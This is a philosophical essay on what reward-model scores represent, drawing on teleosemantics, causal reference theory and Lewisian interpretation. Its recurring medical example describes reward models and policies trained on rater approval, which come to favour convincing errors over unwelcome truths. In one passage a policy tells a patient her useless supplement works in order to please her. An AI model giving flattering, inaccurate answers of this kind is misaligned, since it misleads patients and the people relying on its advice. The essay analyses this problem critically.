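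Ruth Millikan determines what a state means by looking at what uses it. In the frog, the user is the system that catches prey, which persisted because it fed frogs. It could feed them only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the state means that there is food there, and the state is in error when the pellet triggers it. The user can also be another animal. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover, which helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger. On Millikan's theory, a signal can be unreliable as long as it has been right often enough for its users to benefit. This avoids the requirement of certainty that caused trouble for Dretske.

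Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise her view, a perceptual state has content when its function is to be reliably produced by some feature of the environment. A retina can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. The state is therefore accurate when a pellet triggers it, but it would be an error if a damaged detector fired at nothing. Neander argues that this fits the science of vision better, since visual systems represent visible surfaces before they represent anything hidden behind them.

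David Papineau starts with desires, which he takes to be for whatever effect led selection to favour them. A desire that persisted because it got people fed is a desire for food. Beliefs then get their content from the desires they work with. When a hungry person goes to the fridge, the trip will satisfy their desire only if there is food in it, so the belief behind the trip is that there is food in the fridge. This approach offers an account of imperative content, which a reward model's score may turn out to have. Its weakness is that people often don't want the effect that explains their desire. Someone can want sex without wanting babies, even if evolution kept the desire because it led to babies.

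Nicholas Shea drops the requirement of an evolutionary past. As Landau and Keren explain his view, learning and design can also give internal states their functions, provided the states reliably guide the system to success. The system must also use a state because of what it carries information about. A robot that learned to catch flies by trial and error could therefore represent flies without having evolved. Of the four theories, Shea's is the easiest to apply to a neural network.

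### Whether ratings can connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use these theories to argue that a language model trained only on text can have internal states about the world, whatever its readers take its outputs to mean. On their account, a state must carry information about the thing it represents and must have been selected for carrying that information. They don't claim that a model that meets these conditions understands anything or has a mind.

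They think that the information condition is the easier one to meet. People who deal with the world write the text, so its patterns reflect how the world is. This link is indirect, but so are many of the links between people's thoughts and the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

The condition about selection is harder to meet because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next word, and success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that fine-tuning on human feedback adds standards that depend on the world outside the text, such as whether an answer is accurate, harmless or helpful. In their example, judges compare answers solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and training directly on these comparisons, without a reward model, makes the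 preferred answers more likely. States that carry information about the relevant facts persist because they help the model give true answers, so tracking those facts becomes their function. When the model still gets things wrong, these states misrepresent the facts.

More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the wording. Their clearest case is Othello-GPT, which came to track the board while learning to predict moves. They expect this only in limited domains, the best example being games with fixed rules.

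Jumbly Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is fairly marginal and that most of a model's abilities come from the earlier training. He thought it would be odd if such a marginal step determined whether a model means anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate questions. Some very simple organisms have states with content, and a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of correctness without adding much ability.

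The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in February 2026 with the same two conditions. In a post about it later that year, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the content of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien. A model may track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match human concepts. A reward model's score could then be about a property of answers that overlaps with both accuracy and approval but has no human word for it.

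Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate that the judges in their example rank answers by truth. Real judges can only rank answers by what they believe to be true, which is what makes reward models difficult. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy. They also think that philosophers' worries about determinate content are misguided once a theory of content serves a scientific purpose. But the worry has practical consequences for reward models, because someone who thinks the score is about accuracy will expect different answers to score well than someone who thinks it is about approval.

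Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a similar point. He agrees that training is a form of selection and asks what it selects for. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets goes hungry, so its environment corrects its detector. A language model that states a falsehood is penalized only if a rater objects. The rater compares the text with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is derived from the raters' connection to it. Training selects for text that satisfies people who know the world, which isn't the same as selecting for states that track it.

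Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Within days, "outside" means lethal vacuum to them, and they begin to talk differently. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text the settlers have written. He takes this as evidence that the model's states vary with text about a world rather than with the world itself.

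Part of this depends on Cojocariu's theory that only an organism's lived encounters can connect it to things. Without that theory, it isn't clear why a borrowed connection wouldn't count, given the uranium example. A recent emigrant also has outdated assumptions, and we would say that the emigrant was wrong about Mars, not that the emigrant had no thoughts about it. But the question of what training selects for doesn't depend on Cojocariu's theory. It is most serious where raters' opinions are the only source of correction. If the reward were based on patients' recovery, selection would depend more directly on the world.

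### What fitting to choices selects for

In the medical-answers case, we can calculate what training favours. For each recorded choice, gradient descent pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The push is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. A choice the model gave a high probability therefore changes the scores little.

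Suppose that early in training the score depends only on accuracy, with every accurate answer scoring 2.46 points above every wrong one, the gap that best fits the raters' choices. When an unwelcome truth is paired with a convincing error, the model assigns a 92% chance to the rater preferring the truth, but raters prefer the error 86% of the time. Each choice of the error moves the scores towards the error with a strength of 0.92, while each choice of the truth moves them back with a strength of only 0.08. The two effects balance when the error scores 1.79 points above the truth, as it does in the fitted scores. Only about one in 28 recorded pairs is of this kind, but the other pairs also move the scores towards the same final values.

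Training would favour whichever way of scoring has the lowest average loss on the raters' choices.

| What the score separates | Average loss | Unwelcome truth against convincing error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as every answer gets the same score | 0.69 | Tie |
| Accurate answers from wrong ones | 0.42 | Truth scores higher |
| Accurate or convincing answers from clumsy errors | 0.28 | Tie |
| All four kinds, as fitted to the raters | 0.20 | Error scores higher |

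Tracking accuracy lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.42, so it is partly true that training would favour a score because it tracked accuracy. But a score that tracks "accurate or convincing" lowers the loss much further. If the network could only sort answers into two groups, training would put the convincing errors in the same group as the truths. Even if it could use more groups, training would put little pressure on it to separate convincing errors from welcome truths, because giving those two the same score and fitting the rest would raise the loss only from 0.203 to 0.205.

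The claim that training selected the score because it tracked accuracy therefore holds only as long as accuracy predicts approval. When the two diverge, training reduces the score's dependence on accuracy. The frog's case is different, because eating a pellet doesn't feed the frog, whereas giving a convincing error a high score lowers the reward model's loss.

If the raters had never approved an error or rejected a truth, approval and accuracy would have coincided throughout training, and the history would have fitted either as the reward model's content, just as the pond fits both descriptions of the frog's detector. But raters make mistakes, and training selects for matching their approval even then, so the history favours approval as the content. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the finished reward model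 as a proxy for human reviewers, which is roughly what this kind of selection should produce.

Some AI alignment researchers use a shorter formula, that a symbol means whatever some process optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a territory and not the reverse, even though each carries the same amount of information about the other. The mapmaker changes the map to fit the land. Gradient descent similarly changes the scores to fit the raters' choices, so this formula also implies that the scores are about approval, or even just clicks. Its proponents admit that it applies primarily to belief-like states. Once the company starts training the policy, the algorithm instead changes the answers to suit the scores. A state with imperative content needs an account that starts from effects like these, as Papineau's does.

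Shea's and Neander's theories differ slightly on what a network fitted to choices represents. On Shea's theory, the success to be explained is predicting choices, so the score is about approval. A hidden state could still be about accuracy if the network used it to predict approval. In this example, the small difference between 0.205 and 0.203 suggests that training puts little pressure on the network to develop such a state, though it might already have one from its pretraining as a language model.

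On Neander's theory, the score is about features of the text, such as a confident tone or a reassuring conclusion, rather than approval, because only the text produces the score once the model is frozen. These features correspond to the small dark things in the frog example. A high score for a convincing error with those features would then be correct.

### Choosing between reward models

Companies can also select whole reward models. Suppose the medical company has a second candidate, identical to the first except that it gives unwelcome truths the same score as welcome ones, 2.94, perhaps because an engineer added comparisons written by doctors. Its average loss on the raters' choices is 0.30, against 0.20 for the first, so anyone judging the two by how well they predict raters would discard it. But the company trains a policy on each, and doctors check what the policies tell patients.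 The policy trained on the second candidate delivers bad news accurately where the policy trained on the first offers convincing errors, so the company keeps the second candidate.

The company keeps a reward model because its high scores led to accurate answers. This selection process differs from gradient descent, and it favours attributing a different content to the model. If the model later scored a convincing error above the truth, a teleosemanticist could call that a mistake, because the company would not have kept a model that did this regularly.

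What the company selects for also depends on how it judges the policies. If it keeps the reward model whose policy customers rate highest, it is again selecting for approval, but from different raters. Selection can also act only on differences between the candidates. If every candidate preferred convincing errors to unwelcome truths, choosing among them would not have favoured the opposite ranking, however carefully the doctors checked.

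Appealing to selection by developers also reintroduces the company's intentions, which Dretske and Fodor could not use to explain content. The company keeps a reward model because its staff want accurate answers, so the model's content would derive partly from the content of their desires.

Paul Pietroski raises a more serious objection with an imaginary species, the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy the sensation and climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, because that is what benefited the kimu, and she accepts this conclusion. Pietroski thinks it represents red. A kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would hurry towards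 a red flag planted in a crowd of them.

A reward model might respond only to a careful tone, and a company might keep it because careful-sounding answers happened to be accurate in the tests. On Millikan's theory, the model's score would be about accuracy. But the model would also score a carefully worded falsehood highly, because nothing in the network distinguishes it from a carefully worded truth. Millikan replies that what a state represents need not be what triggers it. A tortoise, for example, can represent something as food although it can't perceive nutritional value. That may be right, but then knowing that a score represents accuracy does little to help us predict how the model will score a new kind of answer.

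### What the user of the score needs

For Millikan, the most important question is what uses the score. The immediate user is the algorithm that trains the policy, just as the beavers that dive are the users of the splash. Diving benefits the beavers only if there is danger, but the algorithm can raise the policy's scores even under a random scoring rule, as long as the rule is consistent. If the algorithm succeeds just by raising the score, its success doesn't depend on any fact about the answers, and Millikan's method gives the score no content about accuracy or approval.

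We could also define the user of the score more broadly, as the company's whole process for producing a medical assistant, of which the algorithm is one part. The company presumably keeps using that process because it has produced assistants worth having. If high scores helped because they went to answers that were good for patients, the score would be about value. If the company instead kept the process because customers liked the assistants, the score would be about approval. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics assumes a state already has an organised user and explains content only within that organisation. Biology at least suggests where a frog's prey-catching system begins and ends, but the user in a company could be a few lines of code or the entire business, and the content of the score depends on which we choose.

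The more broadly we define the user of a state, the more conditions must hold for that user to succeed. Richard Hall raised this problem using the example of frogs, which gain nothing from catching a fly if it is infected or if a crow is nearby. Millikan's theory then seems to imply that the frog's state means "food that is not infected, with no crow about". Similarly, an accurate medical answer benefits a patient only if the patient understands it, trusts it and can afford the treatment. If a score's content included all of that, the score would be about human value in a very full sense, but mainly because the theorist had kept adding conditions.

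If the score is instead imperative, its content on Papineau's theory depends on which effect led selection to favour it. While gradient descent fits the reward model, the score doesn't affect any policy, so it can't be selected for such an effect. It acquires imperative content only if the company later keeps or discards reward models according to how the policies trained with them behave. The score of a reward model that a company trained once, used once and never compared with another would have no such content. Training does directly favour the policy's own states for producing answers that score well, but this leaves open whether the policy has a goal and what that goal would be.

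### Weights without a history

If content depends on history, a perfect duplicate without a history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. This Swampman would talk and act just as the original did. But neither evolution nor learning shaped him, so on a standard teleosemantic theory his first thoughts would be about nothing. Cappelen and Dever call this arguably a bad result.

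Neural networks are often copied. When a company copies a reward model to another server, the copy has its weights because training produced them in the original. Defenders of teleosemantics trace biological functions through a similar chain, in which each generation inherits a trait from the one before. On this view, the copy would have the same content as the original, even though nobody trained the copy itself.

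Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a freshly initialised language model whose random weights happen to equal those of a fully trained one. They accept that its states would represent nothing, because without a history there is no principled way to say which of its outputs are successes and which are failures. A reward model whose weights matched by chance would still give convincing errors a score of 2.20, and a policy trained on it would harm just as many patients. So the content of the score can't explain the harm. A teleosemanticist can answer that content instead explains why the scores fit the raters' verdicts. Training selected for that fit in the trained model, whereas the random model's scores fit only by chance.

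Shea agrees that a new Swampman's states have no settled content but thinks they would soon acquire some. Once he acts, gets feedback and settles into patterns that work, his states begin to have functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same of the lucky language model and think even brief fine-tuning would start to connect it to the world. A frozen reward model gets no feedback by itself. But if the company tested the random model against its raters' choices and kept it because it predicted those choices, the model would begin to have a history, and on this view its score would start to be about approval.

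They also consider a model trained only to predict text that happens to end up with the same weights as one fine-tuned on human feedback. It would have whatever content its own training gave it, but none that depends on the feedback. Reward models could produce a less far-fetched version of this case. Two companies could start from the same network and use the same easy medical questions, with one recording which answers patients approve of and the other paying doctors to check which are accurate. If the verdicts never differ on these questions, the two sets of comparisons are identical, and training with the same settings produces identical reward models.

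If only the comparisons count as the training history, the two scores have the same content. If how people produced the comparisons also counts, one score is about approval and the other about accuracy, though no test of the networks could tell them apart. This wider history seems closer to what Coelho Mollo and Millière need, since they appeal to the standards the judges applied. The difference between the companies would affect the weights only once they collected more comparisons in which some true answers were bad news.

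## Reference inherited from human language

Reward models start out as language models, so they have learned from people who used words such as "honest" and "harmful" to talk about honesty and harm. Some philosophers think a network that keeps using these words could inherit their reference. If so, a reward model could be about harm because it uses our word for it, even if its later training rewarded something else and it often misjudged what is harmful.

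### Knowing little and referring anyway

Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that a speaker's beliefs don't determine whom a name refers to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a similar example. Luke, a logic student, has read one sentence about Peano, which said that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and he texts this to a friend. Gödel actually proved it, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better. But his text is still a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

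Kripke explains how a name refers by the chain of speakers who pass it on. Parents name a baby and talk about her to their friends, who talk about her to other people. Each person who picks up the name intends to use it for whoever the previous speaker meant, so someone at the end of the chain can refer to her without being able to describe her.

Hilary Putnam gave a similar account of words for kinds of thing. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community used it for. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Someone who points at an elm and calls it a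 beech still says something false, because ordinary speakers leave it to tree experts to settle what "beech" covers, a practice philosophers call deference.

Tyler Burge applied the point to thoughts as well as words. In his example, a patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but accepts the correction when a doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints. His original belief was a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some broader condition, so he must have shared the community's concept while only partly understanding it.

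Inherited reference is attractive for reward models because it offers a way around the disjunction problem. When a speaker borrows a word, its reference doesn't depend on what the speaker can reliably recognise, so the speaker can misapply the word often and systematically without changing what it refers to.

### Whether a language model can borrow a word

A common objection is that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and a string's form doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories. People used "Peano" to refer to Peano, and this connects the word to him even if the model has no access to that connection, just as it did for Luke. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy somehow learned to hold ordinary conversations, most people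 would accept that his words referred to things he had never encountered.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a language model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community whose use of those words goes back to the referent, and they leave open whether it does. One doubt is whether a model can intend to use a word as others do. Kripke says that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark hasn't borrowed its reference, because they lack this intention. The intention must be undemanding, since small children refer to things without being able to explain what a speech community is, but it is unclear whether a language model could have it.

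Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model can't have the intentions its words would need in order to have meaning. They reason that developers train these models to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. They add that a network encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing in the model selects one meaning. This second argument seems weak, because the numbers are the same only at the network's input. Later layers combine them with information from the surrounding words, and researchers can often tell from those layers' activations which kind of bat the text is about.

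Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is also weaker for an AI judge than for a language model writing on its own. A boy can be tall for a five-year-old but not for a human being, and the speaker's intention normally settles which comparison is meant. They allow that a model can sometimes take the comparison from the user's prompt. "Good" works like "tall", since an answer can be good for a patient, for a medical student or for the company's lawyers. A judge that answers a question in a rubric can take the relevant sense from the people who wrote the rubric.

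In work separate from the paper on human reward, Butlin argues that chatbots could share our concepts but plain language models could not, because the two kinds of system have different purposes. Developers trained GPT-3 only to continue text, so on this view it represents words but not the things they refer to. A medical chatbot has to track a patient's symptoms, so it could have states about rashes and headaches. It could then come to share the public concept of a rash by deferring to people, which requires it to be disposed to change how it uses a word when it learns how they use it. In Butlin's example, a chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a tattoo and stops when the user corrects it.

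An AI judge does better on this test than a frozen reward model, because developers can correct the judge by changing its instructions. Butlin's account also raises again the question of what a reward model's function is. A designed system's function is what its makers intended it to do, so we would still have to ask whether the company built its reward model to predict choices or to recognise good answers.

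### Anchoring a score

A reward model's score isn't a word, so it has no obvious place in a chain of speakers. Cappelen and Dever propose a version of Kripke's theory that could cover it. They think existing theories of reference depend too much on human peculiarities, such as pointing at things and intending to copy other speakers, so they look for a more abstract pattern that machines could also fit. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that labels loan applicants as high or low risk. It neither points at things nor intends to use labels as others do, but programmers trained it on past cases that people had labelled "high risk", adjusting its weights when its output didn't match. For Cappelen and Dever, this training takes the place of Kripke's naming ceremony and anchors the output to the property of being high risk.

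This leaves open whether the anchor is the property that the labelled cases actually share or the one that the labeller meant to mark. Suppose a programmer labels three reliable borrowers "high risk" by mistake. The output might mean "high risk, or one of those three people" if the anchor is the shared property, but it still means "high risk" if the anchor is the intended one.

The two rules also give different results in the medical-answers case. About 19% of the answers that raters approve are wrong, so on the first rule the score is about the raters' approval, which all these answers share, rather than accuracy. But a rater who clicks "approve" presumably means to mark the answer as good, so on the second rule the score is about good answers. A high score for a convincing error is then a mistake, even though the model has matched its training data perfectly. This second result depends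 largely on what the raters intend. A rater following the company's style guide may intend only to mark the answers that comply with it.

Cappelen and Dever choose between such rules by asking which one would give the system's users the most knowledge. If the company's staff took every score above zero to mean that an answer was accurate, they would be right about 86% of those answers. Taking it to mean that raters usually approve of such answers would make them right every time, but they would learn less of what they wanted to know. If convincing errors became rare, the first reading would give them more knowledge than it does now, so the content of a score could change without any change in the network. Cappelen and Dever accept that the setting matters. For example, the best interpretation of SmartCredit can vary with how many applicants speculate in bitcoin.

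One of Cappelen and Dever's harder cases resembles the way developers make reward models by altering language models. Engineers take a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and use a description of eider ducks to reweight it so that it recognises eiders instead. Cappelen and Dever say that whether its outputs are about eiders depends on whether this kind of alteration preserves reference, and they leave that question to a fuller theory. A reward model may keep whatever states the language model had for "honest" and "harmful", but its score is new, and nobody has ever used it to refer to anything.

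### From the word to the number

Reference is most likely to be inherited from human language when the reward comes from a rubric, because the rubric contains the words themselves. Suppose the medical company replaces its raters with a language model and asks it whether each answer is accurate. The judge outputs "yes" for 70% of all answers, which include accurate answers of both kinds and convincing errors. If "accurate" has its ordinary reference, one in seven of these "yes" outputs is wrong. We can call them wrong without defining ideal conditions or finding a period in which the judge made no mistakes.

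LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. People can combine words to describe a goal as precisely as they like, whereas an objective function, the quantity that training maximises or minimises, is only a proxy for the goal.

But the algorithm that trains the policy doesn't use the word. A formula converts "yes" into 1 and "no" into 0, or developers train a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, and the algorithm uses the resulting number. The word "harmful" in a rubric refers to harm, but that doesn't show that the score does. Similarly, a thermostat's dial only sets a temperature, even if someone writes "comfort" beside it. The company could stipulate that 1 stands for an accurate answer, and its staff could then use the number to make true or false claims, even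 if the judge ignored the rubric and rewarded long answers.

A connection inside the network might close this gap. A pretrained network presumably has internal states it uses to process the word "harmful", and these are the best candidates for inherited reference. If changing them changed the score in the right way, we would have some reason to say that the score was about harm. Dependence alone wouldn't be enough, since a credit score depends on income without being about income. How far pretraining affects the scores of real reward models is an empirical question.

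Even when an AI system uses a human word, it may not mean what people mean by it. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that developers need to align an AI system's concepts with ours before they can align its values. They mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of pictures of wolves. They also compare the problem to an adult sharing juice with a young child who thinks the taller of two glasses holds more, even after watching someone pour equal amounts into both. The adult and child will struggle to agree on a fair share because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

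Rane and colleagues draw a more general argument from W. V. O. Quine. In his example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and no amount of watching the speaker will show whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". They conclude that using a language well doesn't establish that two speakers share concepts.

Burge would probably say that if the classifier's label refers to wolves, as it did for the people who labelled the pictures, then the classifier has false beliefs about wolves, or something like them, rather than a concept of snow. Engineers would have to fix the same fault either way. But if Burge is right, a system can share a concept and still be wrong about nearly everything that falls under it, so a judge could refer to harm and still be useless at detecting it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related complaint, that inherited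 histories may connect a model's words to earlier human uses without fully describing how those words refer.

### What "good" refers to

A chain of use has to begin with someone giving a word its reference. People can do this by naming a baby or pointing at some water, but it is harder to see how anyone could have pointed at goodness. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) sets out the simplest extension of Kripke's theory, in which "right" and "wrong" refer to the properties that people first gave those names, as long as each later speaker intended to keep the same reference. Philosophers have found it difficult to make this extension work.

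Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, offers a causal theory that doesn't need a naming ceremony: "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates its use. Roughly, a property regulates a word if the property's effects on people tend, over time, to make what they say with the word approximately true of it. For example, water affected people's observations and experiments, and their beliefs about it became more accurate. Similarly, if some arrangements meet human needs and others don't, people may notice how they fare under each and increasingly apply "good" to those that do, even while they argue about what goodness is.

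Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend an objection to Boyd that they first published in 1991. It adapts Putnam's example:

1. H₂O regulates the use of "water" on Earth, and XYZ regulates it on Twin Earth. If a visitor from Twin Earth denied that H₂O was water, we would conclude that the two planets used the word for different things, not that they disagreed.
2. Now imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide how to act, but where a different property regulates these words. In the version given in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), the property of maximising happiness regulates our use of "right", and conformity to Kant's categorical imperative regulates theirs.
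3. On Boyd's theory, the two planets' words then refer to different properties. If we call a happiness-maximising lie right and they call it wrong, we could both be correct.
4. But it seems clear that we and they disagree about whether to lie.
5. So causal regulation doesn't settle the reference of moral words in the way that it might settle the reference of "water".

Väyrynen (2018) writes in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd's defenders usually try either to explain away the intuition in the fourth step or to revise the account of moral language. Others appeal to the idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others. Väyrynen thinks Boyd needs no such help because his theory already includes an epistemic condition on reference, under which a property must do more than influence how people use a word to be its referent.

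### A model whose "good" follows approval

Suppose the medical company's training has changed how its model uses the word "good", so that the model now calls an answer good when raters would approve of it. A doctor objects that one convincing but incorrect answer is bad, and the model still calls it good.

On a simple reading of Boyd's theory, "good" in the model's outputs refers to approval. The model's output that the answer is good and the doctor's statement that it is bad are then both true, and they don't conflict because they use different senses of the words. This is as hard to accept as the third step of Horgan and Timmons's argument, because the patient has to decide whether to act on the answer, and the two verdicts look like competing advice.

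The epistemic condition may give a better result. The model has probably kept many sentences from human writing, such as "popular advice can be bad", that are false if "good" just means "approved". As long as much of what the model says using "good" is false of approval, approval doesn't regulate the word in Boyd's full sense, even though it determines which answers the model calls good. The case for disagreement would weaken if further training removed those sentences too.

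A defender of the chain theory would instead ask whether the model still belongs to our speech community. If it does, our use fixes the reference of its word, and its verdict on the convincing error is false. But a word's reference can change as it passes between speakers, even if nobody intends it. Gareth Evans's example is "Madagascar", which named part of the African mainland until European travellers mistakenly used it for the island. If enough people learned to use "helpful" from chatbots that applied it to whatever raters liked, its reference might eventually change in the same way.

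Alternatively, the model may not be a party to any moral disagreement. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, treats the ethics of current systems as an extension of their designers' ethics, and sometimes of their users'. On Lu's account, a system that adjusts its outputs to earn more reward isn't revising moral principles of its own. The doctor would then be disagreeing with the company or its raters.

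### What a value word does in deciding

The people of Moral Twin Earth seem to disagree with us because they use "right", as we do, to settle how to act. On Ralph Wedgwood's view, this role determines what the word refers to. He holds that someone who judges that one action is better for them to do, all things considered, is rationally required to prefer it. The word refers to whatever relation between actions would make preferences based on such judgments correct. Since "right" has the same kind of role on both planets, it refers to the same thing on both, and the people on at least one planet are making mistakes.

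Matti Eklund asks whether a word's role in deciding what to do is enough to fix what it refers to. If it isn't, another community could use a word to decide what to do exactly as we use "ought", yet refer to a different property. We would then face an awkward question about why we should be guided by our word and not theirs, since any answer that used "should" would already be using our own.

Conceptual-role theories look promising for reward models because the score determines which answers become more likely during the policy's training. If that role were enough to give the score its meaning, a score of 2.20 for a convincing but wrong answer would be a false judgement that the policy ought to give such an answer.

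However, a thermostat's dial determines when the boiler comes on, and a chess program's evaluation determines its next move, and neither seems to be about what ought to be done. Wedgwood's account depends on rational commitment. A person who judges an action better overall but doesn't prefer it is irrational, whereas a training algorithm that lowers the probability of a high-scoring answer merely has a bug. So the score's practical role seems too limited to make it about what ought to be done. A state inside the policy that weighed different considerations and determined the policy's actions would be a better candidate, even if it had no connection with the word "good".

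A model can also use the word "good" without the word guiding its choices. It might sort answers into good and bad exactly as a careful person would, while the sorting had no effect on which answers it gave. On an account like Wedgwood's, its "good" would still lack the role that makes our word about what to do. And a state that did have the right role could still be wrong every time.

### Whom to defer to about value

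A model could defer to doctors and clinical trials about medical accuracy, but it is much less clear whom it could defer to about harm. A doctor may know how often a drug damages the liver but have no special authority on whether a frightened patient should hear the figure today. Patients, raters, ethicists and the company's policy staff could all claim a say, and people don't agree on which of them, if any, are the experts.

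Whom the model defers to affects what its words are about. If it defers to its raters as most people defer to botanists, the raters can't all be wrong together about what is good, so "good" in the model's sense amounts to rater approval. If it defers to English speakers in general, no group's verdict is final, because English speakers argue about what is good. They can hear that every rater approved of an answer and still ask whether it was good, without seeming to misunderstand the word.

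*Against and For Ethical Naturalism* presents David Brink's proposal as an alternative to Boyd's. Brink suggests that moral speakers intend to refer to whatever features of actions matter in justifying those actions to one another. Speakers would then defer to the better argument and not to any particular group. A rater with this intention who approved a convincing but wrong answer would have tried and failed to mark an answer that people could justify.

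It is harder to see how a reward model could defer in this way. By Butlin's test, the model would have to change how it uses the score when it received good reasons to think an approved answer was bad. Developers could repeat the medical textbook test, replacing the passage with such reasons. They would also need to try bad reasons that sound equally persuasive, because a model fitted to approval may have learned to respond to both.

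## Interpretation and natural properties: content is what makes best sense of the whole system

Causal theories, teleosemantics and inherited reference are all attempts to connect a system's states to the world one at a time. Interpretationists instead ask which beliefs, desires and meanings would make the best sense of everything the system does, and they hold that its states have whatever content that interpretation gives them.

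Donald Davidson developed the idea by imagining a radical interpreter, who has to work out what a stranger means and what she believes at the same time. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, traces David Lewis's version to a 1974 paper that began as a response to Davidson. The interpreter is only a device for stating the theory, since people have beliefs whether or not anyone interprets them.

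An interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together, because a single action fits many combinations of the two. Suppose the medical company's policy tells a patient that her favourite supplement works, when it does nothing. The policy might aim at accuracy and falsely believe the supplement works, or it might aim at approval and know the truth. If the policy also tells a pharmacist that the supplement is useless, the false belief becomes implausible, and a desire for approval better explains both answers.

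### Too many interpretations

Hilary Putnam argued that the way people use words always fits far too many interpretations. Suppose the company numbers its medical answers and arranges them in a circle, so that the first comes after the last. An interpreter could take each number in the company's records to refer to the next answer in the circle, and take "accurate" to mean "comes directly after an accurate answer". The record "Answer 3 is accurate" would then say that Answer 4 comes directly after an accurate answer, which is true exactly when Answer 3 is accurate. With similar changes to the rest of the vocabulary, every sentence keeps its truth value while almost every word changes its reference. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) gives the example of an interpretation on which "that puffin" refers to a small furry creature orbiting Alpha Centauri.

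In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) considers the view that our words simply refer to whatever would make our total theory true. On this view, any consistent theory is true if the world contains enough things, because some assignment of referents will make it true. A scientific theory that had passed every possible test therefore couldn't be false. Putnam accepted this conclusion, but Lewis finds it incredible and infers that something else must constrain reference.

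Causation is an obvious candidate for the constraint that fixes reference, but Putnam objects that a statement of this constraint is just more theory, because an interpreter can reinterpret the word "cause" like any other word. Lewis replies that the constraint requires words to stand in the right relation to their referents, which doesn't depend on a sentence describing that relation. Likewise, a reward model's score is about accuracy if it stands in the right relation to accuracy, whether or not the company documents this.

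The problem also arises for thought. In *New Work*, Lewis describes an interpretation of a subject as a pair of functions, C and V. C gives the probability the subject assigns to each way the world could be, and V gives how desirable the subject finds it. The interpretation fits if the subject always does what has the highest expected value according to C and V.

Suppose a policy chooses between a careful answer and a careless one and never learns what happens to the patient. On a kind interpretation, it expects 90% of patients to recover after the careful answer and 50% after the careless one, and it values a recovery at 10 and a death at 0. The expected values are then 9 for the careful answer and 5 for the careless one. On a sinister interpretation, it expects the careful answer to kill 90% of patients and the careless one to kill 50%, and it values a death at 10 and a recovery at 0. The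 expected values are the same, so the policy gives the careful answer on both interpretations. No evidence about its behaviour could separate them, because they differ only about outcomes that the policy never observes.

Lewis therefore adds a principle of charity. The interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. This sometimes means attributing mistakes, since someone who has lived among liars may reasonably believe false things.

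### Helpful, or helpful until the situation changes

Charity works partly through what Lewis calls eligibility. Some properties, such as being made of silver, mark real similarities between things, and Lewis calls these natural. Others, such as being grue, are gerrymandered. A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Lewis holds that the more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be what a word or thought is about. Other philosophers call this reference magnetism, because natural properties seem to attract reference. The best interpretation balances eligibility against fit. We can still refer to grue things, but we have to define the word first.

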